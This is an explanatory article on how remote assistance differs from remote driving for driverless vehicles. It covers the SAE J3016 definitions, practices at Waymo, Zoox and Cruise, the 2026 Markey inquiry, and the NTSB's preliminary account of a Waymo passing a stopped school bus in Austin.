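# Remote assistance and remote driving: two ways for people to support vehicles with no one at the wheel

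## Driving, advising and the definitions that separate them

Remote assistance and remote driving are two ways for people at a distance to support road vehicles with no one in the driver's seat. In remote assistance, a person answers a question from the vehicle's onboard system or suggests a path, and the onboard system keeps driving. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox say they work this way, and Cruise, a former competitor, said it did. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network. The German company Vay delivers rental cars this way. People often call both arrangements "teleoperation", which obscures the main difference between them, namely whether a human or a machine has to notice a cyclist and brake.

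### The driving task and its layers

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers and regulators call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and prepared the 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

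The central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which includes detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning maneuvers
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures

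J3016 follows a 1985 scheme by J. A. Michon that divides a driver's effort into operational, tactical and strategic layers. Operational effort is split-second control, such as the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. Tactical effort is the choice of maneuvers, including whether to overtake, when to change lanes and how fast to go. Strategic effort is trip planning, including the choice of destination, departure time and route. Driving as a whole involves all three, but the dynamic driving task includes only operational and tactical effort.

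### Level 4 automation and the minimal risk condition

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

J3016 has six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver still performs part of the driving task and supervises the rest. At Level 3, an ADS performs all of it, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS also handles the fallback, the response to a failure or to conditions outside its limits. Its designers do not count on anyone to step in. A Level 4 ADS works only inside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base,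 in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Level 5 has no such limits. Driverless robotaxis and trucks are Level 4.

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle might park on the shoulder or simply stop in its current path, so a car blocking traffic in a live lane can still meet the definition. A Level 4 vehicle is designed to stop safely without human help, but it may well need help to start moving again.

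### How J3016 defines the two functions

The 2021 revision defined both remote assistance and remote driving. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the interviewer suggested that the two terms were somewhat ahead of where the industry then stood. The committee's chair answered that they were among the more important changes.

Section 3.23 defines remote assistance as a remotely located human providing "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation", in response to an event, so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. According to the notes, the ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task even while a person assists it, and the person may give it revised goals or tasks. SAE International offers two examples. In one, a vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot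 proceed, and a person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to go on.

Section 3.24 defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT and/or DDT fallback" by a remote driver, where DDT stands for the dynamic driving task. Remote driving includes braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. The remote driver performs or completes the watching and responding, and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. According to a note, remote driving is not driving automation. The committee declined to use "teleoperation" because the literature does not define it consistently.

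The phrase "part or all" covers more than one might expect. In one of the examples, a driver stands outside a car with a Level 2 parking feature and holds down a button on the key fob while the car steers and brakes to park itself. The driver only watches the car's path and lets go of the button if, say, a dog runs in front of the car. SAE International classes that person as a remote driver because watching for hazards and responding to them is part of the driving task. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only creates conditions that the ADS then takes into account.

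Both definitions therefore depend on who performs the driving task in real time. Distance does not matter, since the person with the key fob may stand a few steps from the car. Human help can also be decisive and still count as assistance, as in the case of the empty bag, where a person decides whether the car moves at all.

This test is hard to apply because J3016 lists classifying objects and planning maneuvers as driving subtasks. The person who recognizes the bag has classified an object, and the person who supplies a path around roadworks has planned a maneuver. These examples fit the definition only if the ADS continues to do both jobs itself as the vehicle moves, using the human's answer as one more input. A proposal to a United Nations working group, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the same arrangement, in which the ADS needs support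 for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, report a general consensus that J3016 deals inadequately with collaboration between humans and machines. Remote assistance is one such collaboration, and J3016 assigns the whole driving task to the machine.

J3016 also assigns roles according to what the manufacturer designed the system to do, regardless of what happens on a given day. SAE International cautions that observation alone cannot establish a feature's level. A bystander who sees an empty car steer around an obstacle cannot tell whether it is supported by remote assistance or remote driving.

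No later edition has changed these definitions. SAE International's catalogue dates the latest revision to 30 April 2021, and the technically equivalent international version, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still in its first edition. Work on a successor began on 8 August 2023, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

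### The 2023 best practice

J3016 defines terms but does not cover how to run a remote assistance center. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program affiliated with SAE International, addressed that subject in a 25-page best practice dated 28 November 2023. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It also lists examples of triggers, which are circumstances the ADS cannot handle and that lead it to request assistance.

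In remote assistance, the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts a request, and the assistance agent responds. Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, described an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines on the road lead onto the shoulder, where road rules normally forbid driving. The ADS can read the lines but requests confirmation before following them. The agent looks at the sensor data and confirms, and the ADS follows the lines around the equipment.

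Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, says it led the effort to write these definitions. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that under the best practice, assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task, and that the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora had an interest in this definition because it wanted guidance that distinguished remote assistance from direct remote control. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, nevertheless reads the document the same way. He told AutoVision News that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation, so frequent calls for help might be a problem for a company's economics but not for safety. He saw danger in a vehicle that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing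 it".

Koopman's reading depends on the ADS catching an agent's wrong answer. If an agent mistakes a block of concrete for an empty bag and the ADS accepts the mistake, the advice was critical to safety, however the best practice classifies it. The best practice is voluntary, as is J3016. In August 2026, the consortium added a companion document on training and human factors, AVSC (2026).

### Monitoring, dispatch and passenger support

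People in a remote operations center also do work that is neither assistance nor driving. One employee may do several of these jobs in a shift, and the definitions apply to what the employee is doing at a given moment, whatever their job title.

Passive monitoring means watching vehicles, for example their condition and cargo, with no duty to step in at once. Remote assistance begins with an event and ends when the vehicle can proceed. Waymo draws this distinction in *Advice, not control* (2026), where it says that its agents do not continuously monitor vehicles but respond to specific requests from the ADS. Monitoring stops being passive once the watcher has to prevent a crash. J3016 implies this in its key fob example, and the British standards body BSI (2023) makes it explicit. Its definition of remote driving includes any monitoring of the driving environment, from beyond line of sight,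 "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under that definition, a person at a desk who watches a moving car, ready to press a stop button, would be a remote driver even if they never pressed it.

Dispatch belongs to the strategic layer. In J3016, a dispatcher puts a vehicle into driverless service by engaging its ADS. Choosing destinations and start times also counts as dispatch, even when the same person gives remote assistance. Giving a vehicle a new destination is therefore dispatch, while giving it a new path around roadworks is assistance. Companies use the word more loosely. Interiano likens Aurora's agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers today, whereas Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because, it says, those dispatchers actively follow a flight for its whole duration.

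Passenger support is help for people, such as a rider who asks why the car has stopped or a bystander who wants it moved. J3016 defines remote assistance as advice to a vehicle, so a conversation with a rider falls outside it, and the 2023 best practice also keeps customer support separate. BSI, however, includes information for occupants and other road users in remote assistance, while Australia's National Transport Commission places such help under remote monitoring. Figures for "remote assistance" from different countries may therefore cover different work.

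International rulemakers have yet to settle the terms. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. According to a proposal for the next version of the UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of those functions, remote termination. The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

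### A blocked lane, worked both ways

Suppose a delivery van has stopped with its hazard lights on, blocking the only lane in its direction on a city street. Passing it means crossing the center line. Two cars with empty driver's seats come up behind it. One has an ADS and remote assistance, and the other has a remote driver and no ADS.

In the assisted car, the ADS detects the van and brakes behind it without human help. The ADS cannot determine whether the van is waiting in traffic or will stay there for ten minutes, so it sends a request with its camera images. An assistance agent sees a courier carrying boxes into a shop and suggests a path around the van. The agent has interpreted the scene and chosen a route, while the ADS still tracks everything that moves nearby. It checks the suggested path against what its sensors currently detect and waits for an oncoming cyclist to pass. Motional,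 another robotaxi developer, described a similar division of work in a letter published with Interiano's. Its agent approves the vehicle's own plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes around a blocked area, and the ADS evaluates its surroundings again before it moves.

The car pulls out. When it is halfway past the van, the courier steps into the road, and the ADS must detect the courier and brake. The agent may still be watching or may already be helping another vehicle, and the design does not rely on the agent to react. If the connection drops at this point, the ADS on board is still driving and can complete the pass or stop.

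In the other car, the remote driver sees the van on a screen and presses a brake pedal, and the network carries the command to the car. The driver notices the courier, concludes that the van will not move soon, looks for oncoming traffic, signals and turns the wheel. The driver sends steering and speed commands continuously and corrects them from moment to moment, so an onboard system has no path to check. When the courier steps out, the driver must spot the movement on the screen and brake. Latency, the delay on the link, slows this response twice, as the picture travels to the driver and as the command travels back. Automatic emergency braking in the car might act sooner, but under J3016 such a momentary intervention does not take over the driver's role. If the connection drops while the car is on the wrong side of the road, the car has no driver and needs a separate means of stopping.

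One vehicle could use both models on the same trip, because the roles in J3016 can follow one another even though they do not overlap. An agent who stopped suggesting paths and began to steer the first car from a desk would become its remote driver at that moment, provided the company had built the car to allow remote steering. Aurora, Motional and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, told Markey that they had not built their vehicles to allow it.

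| In the blocked lane | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who perceives | The ADS throughout; the agent interprets the scene on request | The remote driver, through the car's cameras |
| Who decides | The agent suggests a path; the ADS determines whether and when to take it | The remote driver |
| Who acts | The ADS | The remote driver, over the network |
| Who can stop the car | The ADS at any moment; in some designs the agent can also direct it to stop | The remote driver; automatic emergency braking may also act |

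## How remote assistance works at Waymo, Zoox and Cruise

Public knowledge of remote assistance comes mainly from the companies that provide it. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked what their assistance agents may do, where the agents work, how the companies train them and how often vehicles need their help. All seven had replied by late March, and Markey's office published their letters in one file with Interiano's letter. His staff sent follow-up questions and wrote a report on the answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

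The companies had an interest in presenting their vehicles as independent, and few outsiders have checked their accounts. An auditor examined Waymo's program in 2025, the first such audit that Waymo knows of. Still, the letters and the companies' earlier publications are detailed enough to show how a request is handled from start to finish.

### How a request reaches an agent

The ADS requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer for the public, gives the example of a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern seem to close or shift a lane. The ADS may contact an agent to confirm which lane is closed. Motional's example is unusual traffic control in a pickup area. Zoox calls its service TeleGuidance and its agents "tacticians". It told Markey that the ADS notifies them only when it needs more input.

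A car can request assistance without being stuck. According to Waymo's letter, the ADS also sends requests when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". A count of requests therefore includes precautionary checks as well as real obstacles.

Waymo sorts requests by type and matches each one with an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools covered by their certification, and agents cannot change their own permissions. Applicants take tests for color blindness and spatial recognition, and trainees practice on recordings of real events. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before answering live requests again.

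About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. If one center has an outage, the system automatically reassigns its work to another. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Markey's office objected that those agents hold Philippine driver's licenses, so they have not had to pass an American driving exam. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for agents in the United States.

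Whether an agent has an American driver's license matters most when the question is about traffic law, and much less when the agent only has to recognize an empty bag. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, and Markey's staff could not say whether that agent had an American license.

Zoox keeps all its tacticians in the United States, at more than one center, and tracks their workload in real time. If they have too much work, Zoox can transfer sessions to another center, bring in more tacticians or make fewer robotaxis available, according to its letter. A shortage of tacticians can therefore limit the number of robotaxis on the road.

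### What the agent sees

A Waymo agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives around it. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps because the agent joins in the middle of a scene. For example, a truck that stopped two seconds ago looks parked in a live image, but a recording of the last minute shows that it was just moving.

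Zoox gives its tacticians similar information. Their tool shows what the ADS sees and hears, and it adds what the ADS plans to do next. A tactician can compare the plan with the scene and may notice, for example, that the car plans to wait behind a vehicle whose driver has walked away.

Companies give their remote staff different access to the cabin and to riders' information. Motional's agents can use only the exterior cameras and sensors and get no video or sound from inside. Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. Zoox says its tacticians cannot see riders' personal information.

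### What the agent can enter

Waymo says its agents' tasks range in complexity from checking the cabin to suggesting a path. The agents' inputs also differ in how much they affect the driving.

Cabin checks have the least influence on the car's driving. An agent reports whether anyone is in the car or whether the seats are clean. The answer may affect whether the car can take its next rider, but not how it steers or brakes.

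The next type of request is a question with a short answer, such as which lane the cones close. How much the answer matters depends on what the car does with it. After a suspected collision, Waymo's system asks a person to confirm that one occurred, but the ADS is built to pull over with or without the confirmation. At a dark traffic signal, however, a "yes" may send the car into the intersection, so a mistaken one could put it in the path of cross traffic.

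An agent can also tell a Waymo car that a lane is closed. This changes the route indirectly, because the ADS removes the lane from its options and plans a new path itself. Asking the car to use a particular lane is more direct, but the ADS still decides when to change lanes and how fast to go.

Motional and May Mobility rely more on having people approve plans that the car proposes. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle may already have planned the maneuver, but it cannot go beyond its usual limits until a person approves. The company says its agents have no access to the steering, braking or speed controls. Its software also blocks expired commands, in case an approval arrives after the scene has changed.

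A path suggestion influences the car more than the other inputs do, and Waymo reserves it for the most complex cases. Waymo gives the example of one of its cars and a truck blocking each other on a narrow street. Its cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets the car use one to make room for the truck to pass.

Waymo's letter describes a video from the same explainer in which the car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, and the agent then suggests that it rejoin the road. A single problem can take several suggestions, and the ADS chooses when to carry out each one.

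Some inputs are discrete commands, which are single instructions rather than information or continuous steering. For example, Motional's agents may direct a car to move or to stop safely in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. Motional says the ADS still carries out the maneuver. Waymo and Tesla also told Markey about low-speed tools that come closer to driving.

### What the car does while it waits

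On average, a Waymo car receives advice "a matter of seconds" after requesting it. That includes transmission in both directions and the agent's time to study the scene and respond. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving and looking for its own solution. Waymo says the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. For example, if a delivery van pulls away, the car no longer needs advice on how to pass it.

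Motional describes a more cautious sequence, in which its car makes a safe maneuver, such as a controlled stop, and requests help. The car is therefore stopped or moving very slowly during most sessions. Aurora's trucks cannot simply stop in a freeway lane and wait. If nobody answers a truck's request, the ADS is supposed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

All these designs are meant to keep the vehicle safe if no answer comes, but it may have to stay where it is. On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals along major streets. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask an agent to confirm that they should proceed. The outage caused a backlog of these requests, which by about 5 p.m. far exceeded their usual number.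 Cars that had asked for confirmation waited at intersections until an agent responded.

Waymo's statement that most requests resolve themselves is probably accurate for ordinary days, but the outage shows that it does not apply equally to every kind of request. A car at a dark traffic signal could not resolve its request by waiting, as it could if another vehicle were briefly blocking its way, and the citywide power failure led many cars to send the same request at once.

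### How a session ends

Most Waymo sessions end within seconds. The car proceeds, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle in the fleet. Nobody watches the rest of the trip. Some sessions end without advice because the ADS has already found a solution, and the ADS can also reject advice.

If the car remains stopped, Waymo may send its roadside assistance staff to retrieve it manually. A Motional car stays in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send a field crew. A lost connection also ends the session. Waymo says its cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, while Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one.

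Waymo's Event Response Team handles collisions. Its members are senior agents who all work in the United States. They talk with police and riders, collect data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. This work is mostly coordination and doesn't give the team a general ability to move a car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

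After a session, the companies use the record to correct agents and improve the software. May Mobility records its agents' screens and logs every proposal they make. When an agent could have handled a session better, the company turns the event into a training simulation. Motional uses the paths its agents have reviewed as training data, aiming to reduce requests across the fleet.

Motional's letter contains one of the few figures on the results. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. After Motional improved lane changes and other avoidance maneuvers, the share fell to about 6%. This suggests that its cars became better at handling these obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they request help overall, and the share would also have fallen if other kinds of requests had increased.

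### Who watches the cars at Waymo and Zoox

Waymo rules out continuous monitoring. Zoox told Markey that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS requests help. Zoox could be describing passive monitoring, with no duty to step in at once.

Federal regulators, however, gave Zoox's staff a more active role. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needed permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA (2025) granted it for a demonstration program but required Zoox to have a trained remote assistant on duty whenever the vehicles were operating. That person had to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over "should the need arise". NHTSA also noted that Zoox had said in its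 application that tacticians would monitor the operation to keep passengers and vehicles safe.

A person who must be ready to stop a car has some responsibility before the car sends a request. This is hard to reconcile with the account in which the tactician is not involved until then. The two accounts are compatible if the tactician intervenes for slower problems, such as a rider in distress or a closed road ahead, and leaves collision avoidance to the ADS. Zoox told Markey that its tacticians do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

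NHTSA used the J3016 terms and classified this work as remote assistance. Under BSI's broader definition of remote driving, the classification would depend on how quickly the tactician is supposed to act. NHTSA separately allowed remote driving for recovering or repositioning a vehicle and for other short field operations.

The permission barred Zoox from collecting fares and ran until August 4, 2026. Later that month the company began charging riders in Las Vegas under a federal exemption for a limited number of vehicles. By then its robotaxis had driven about 3 million miles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

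### Cruise from 2022 to 2024

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was the first robotaxi company whose use of remote assistance became a public controversy. In a passenger safety plan for California regulators, Cruise (2022) described a process much like Waymo's. When a car could not find its way, such as at a blocked road, it requested help within seconds and joined a queue that the company's "advisors" watched continuously. Software matched the car with an advisor, who saw its exterior video and a map from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The advisor could confirm what an object was or help the car navigate around the problem. If the car detected someone in a front seat, it would not operate until an advisor authorized it to continue.

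Cruise said that this team did not perform the dynamic driving task. A smaller group of experts within the team had wider powers. They could direct a car to pull over, change what Cruise called its "autonomous state", lock the doors, roll down the windows, sound the horn and turn on the hazard lights. In an emergency such as a fire, staff could mark an area on the map for cars to avoid.

Ordinary advisors spent a week in the classroom, two hours on a closed course and three weeks shadowing colleagues. Experts trained for about six more weeks, mostly shadowing more senior staff.

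Cruise grounded its fleet of nearly 1,000 vehicles in October 2023 after a crash that injured a pedestrian. The New York Times reported in November that Cruise's remote workers had been intervening every 2.5 to five miles (as cited in Michigan Public, 2023). The newspaper wrote that they often had to "do something to remotely control a car" after the car signaled a problem.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the online forum Hacker News that people assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. He considered this low enough that reducing it further would save little money. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. She added that cars often opened a session before they were certain they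 needed help, and that the advisor gave the car information about finding its way but did not control it.

The company's figure fell within the newspaper's range. They disagreed mainly about what the workers did. "Intervening" suggests a supervisor who corrects a car's mistakes, while Cruise described an advisor who responds to its requests for help.

Cruise's two numbers give a rough idea of how long a session lasted. Assuming a car averaged 12 miles per hour in city traffic, it would cover four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes. Two to four percent of that time is between 24 seconds and one minute, which is long enough for a person to study a scene and suggest a path. Such a small share also rules out people secretly driving the cars most of the time. The numbers don't show whether the person advised or steered during a session, so the evidence on this is Cruise's own description of its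 system.

Vogt had left the company by mid-November 2023. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work because of the time and resources involved. It planned to combine Cruise's technical staff with its own to develop driver assistance and, eventually, autonomous personal vehicles.

### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles request help. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing but treats the figures as trade secrets. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure assistance in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, declined to give details for reasons that included security and privacy.

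Markey's office argued that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo responded that the raw number of requests doesn't matter for understanding how well its automated driving system performs, since the system resolves most of them alone. It also said that requests per mile had fallen substantially, but gave no figure.

Markey had addressed part of this objection by also asking what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests the car resolved by itself. Waymo withheld that number too.

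May Mobility's objection is stronger. Cruise cars often opened sessions as a precaution, while a Motional car normally makes a safe maneuver before requesting help. The same street could therefore produce many sessions for one company and few for another. A fair comparison would require the companies to agree on what counts as a session and to report separately how often a person's answer changed what the car did.

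Koopman's view that frequent calls are more an economic problem than a safety problem depends on agents keeping up with them. During the San Francisco outage they couldn't, and requests backed up. The rate of calls on ordinary days would not have predicted that backlog, but figures by type of request could show which questions leave a car waiting for a person.

The companies also withheld much of their internal policy. Waymo refused to release its operating manuals, the ratio of agents to vehicles, the specific limits of its system and detailed incident logs. Markey asked every company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and only Motional stated directly that it had had none.

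For Zoox, at least, a regulator has had access to the missing figures. The 2025 permission required Zoox to send NHTSA a monthly report on every unplanned input that helped a vehicle continue its trip, including a simple confirmation from a remote assistant. Each entry had to give the time, location, weather, vehicle speed and software version. Zoox also had to report each vehicle's mileage, so NHTSA could calculate how often per mile the robotaxis needed help.

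## Whether the vehicle can refuse bad advice

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the ADS only if the ADS can turn advice down. If a car had to do whatever an assistance agent told it, the agent would command the car without ever touching a control. The companies therefore rely on a right of refusal. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The ADS can judge advice independently of the person who gives it.
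2. The ADS rejects advice that is unsafe.
3. A human mistake therefore cannot cause unsafe driving.

The conclusion follows only if the ADS judges well enough to catch the mistakes that agents actually make.

### What the companies promise

All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey gave some version of this assurance, according to his office. In the letters published with Interiano's, Nuro says its system is designed to override any input that could create a safety risk, and May Mobility says its ADS must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox makes the broadest promise, saying its robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if a tactician's picture of the scene is out of date.

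Waymo's firmest commitment covers only path suggestions. It says the ADS is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". About advice in general, it says only that the ADS can reject what it considers inappropriate or unsafe, which leaves open how often it does so. Tesla's letter makes no equivalent promise about advice. It lists conditions for accepting a remote command, such as a good connection and healthy vehicle systems. Those conditions limit the harm a bad command could do, but they don't test whether the command is right.

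Zoox's wording also leaves out a problem that affects every company. A car can check advice only against its own estimate of its surroundings, which its software builds from sensor data and maps. If that estimate is accurate, the check will reveal an agent's mistake, but if it is wrong or uncertain, the car may not detect any conflict.

### Advice the car can check and advice it cannot

A path suggestion is relatively easy to check because the vehicle's sensors already measure the space it covers. The ADS can test whether anything occupies the path or is about to enter it, and does not need the agent's reasons for choosing that path. The Waymo car in the company's 2024 video applied this test when it waited for a cyclist before following its agent's suggestion. Motional says its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the agent has suggested. The test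 also catches advice that was right when the agent gave it but became wrong when someone stepped into the road.

Advice about what a scene means is harder to check. An agent may have to say whether a row of cones closes a lane or whether a bus is loading children. The ADS often requests this kind of answer because its own estimate is uncertain, so it can check the answer only against that estimate.

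A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an ADS considers it equally likely that a school bus's warning signals are on or off, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. An agent answers that the signals are off. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the chance that they are on falls from 50% to 1%:

(0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01

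If the ADS had started with a 99% probability that the signals were on, the same answer would have lowered it to 50%, and a cautious system would stay where it was. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but the car can resist the mistake only in the second, where it had little need for the agent's help.

Waymo does not explain in its letter how much weight its system gives to an answer. When the ADS requests help only as a precaution, however, it has already assessed the situation with high confidence and could reject a wrong answer on that basis. Whether the car can check advice therefore depends on both the kind of advice and the car's own assessment.

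A vehicle may also be able to check only part of the advice it gets. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, describes a construction zone where some cones are out of line and others have fallen over. An agent tells the car that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. According to Miller, the ADS then checks whether it can see the left lane clearly, whether anything is in it and whether the guidance matches its sensor data. If something doesn't match, the car can request clarification or stay in a safe state.

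The sensors can confirm that the left lane is empty, but an empty lane may still be closed. Workers might have closed it because the concrete is fresh or because they are about to send oncoming traffic through it. The ADS needed the agent because it could not tell from the cones whether the lane was closed.

The companies design their vehicles to stay safe if no answer comes, but wrong advice could still cause a vehicle to leave a safe position.

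### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented test of the right of refusal took place in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings on March 3. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transportation incidents and recommends improvements but does not regulate companies. The account below comes from its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

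At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median, and the speed limit is 35 miles per hour. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended the two stop arms on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped.

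A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane to its left. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus crashed.

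The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centers, and the stop arms were still extended when the car drove off, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown them.

The question may have contributed because it asked two things at once: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who thought either was false would answer "no." Separate questions would have shown which fact the agent disputed, and the car might have been able to check one of them, since a yellow bus marked "school bus" is easier to identify than a flashing light seen from an angle.

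Other traffic could also have misled both the car and the agent. Reuters, in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. In its published account, the NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other. In any case, moving traffic is poor evidence that a bus isn't loading. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, most by human drivers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

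The case counts against the companies' argument, but which premise failed depends on how much evidence the ADS had that the signals were on before the answer arrived. It had already stopped, so it had presumably detected some reason to. If its evidence about the signals was unclear, it had little basis for rejecting the "no", and the first premise failed. If it had good evidence that they were on, the second premise failed, because it followed the answer when it should have refused. The car's internal estimates would settle the matter, but the NTSB has not published them.

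A third possibility is that the car would have left regardless of the answer. The sequence of question, answer and movement makes this less likely, but other Waymo cars had driven away from stopped school buses for reasons unrelated to remote advice.

### What Waymo changed

A month before the January case, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were illegally passing school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and should move. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove past an extended stop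 arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior and reported no collisions.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that getting out of another vehicle's way would no longer take priority over waiting for a school bus with active signals. It also made other, unspecified improvements to how the cars behave near school buses. In December, the company said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

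The January case came eight weeks after the update was complete. The new priority governs what the car does once the ADS has determined that a school bus's signals are active. In January, a person answering a query from the car said the signals were not active. If the ADS accepted that answer, the new priority would not have applied.

The NTSB's investigation remains open. It covers similar incidents in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency plans to issue safety recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Neither the NTSB's preliminary account nor the recall report describes a change to how the ADS treats an agent's answer.

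In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will try to determine what caused them, which matters for the right of refusal because footage from a bus camera would look the same whether the fault was in the advice or in the car's own reasoning.

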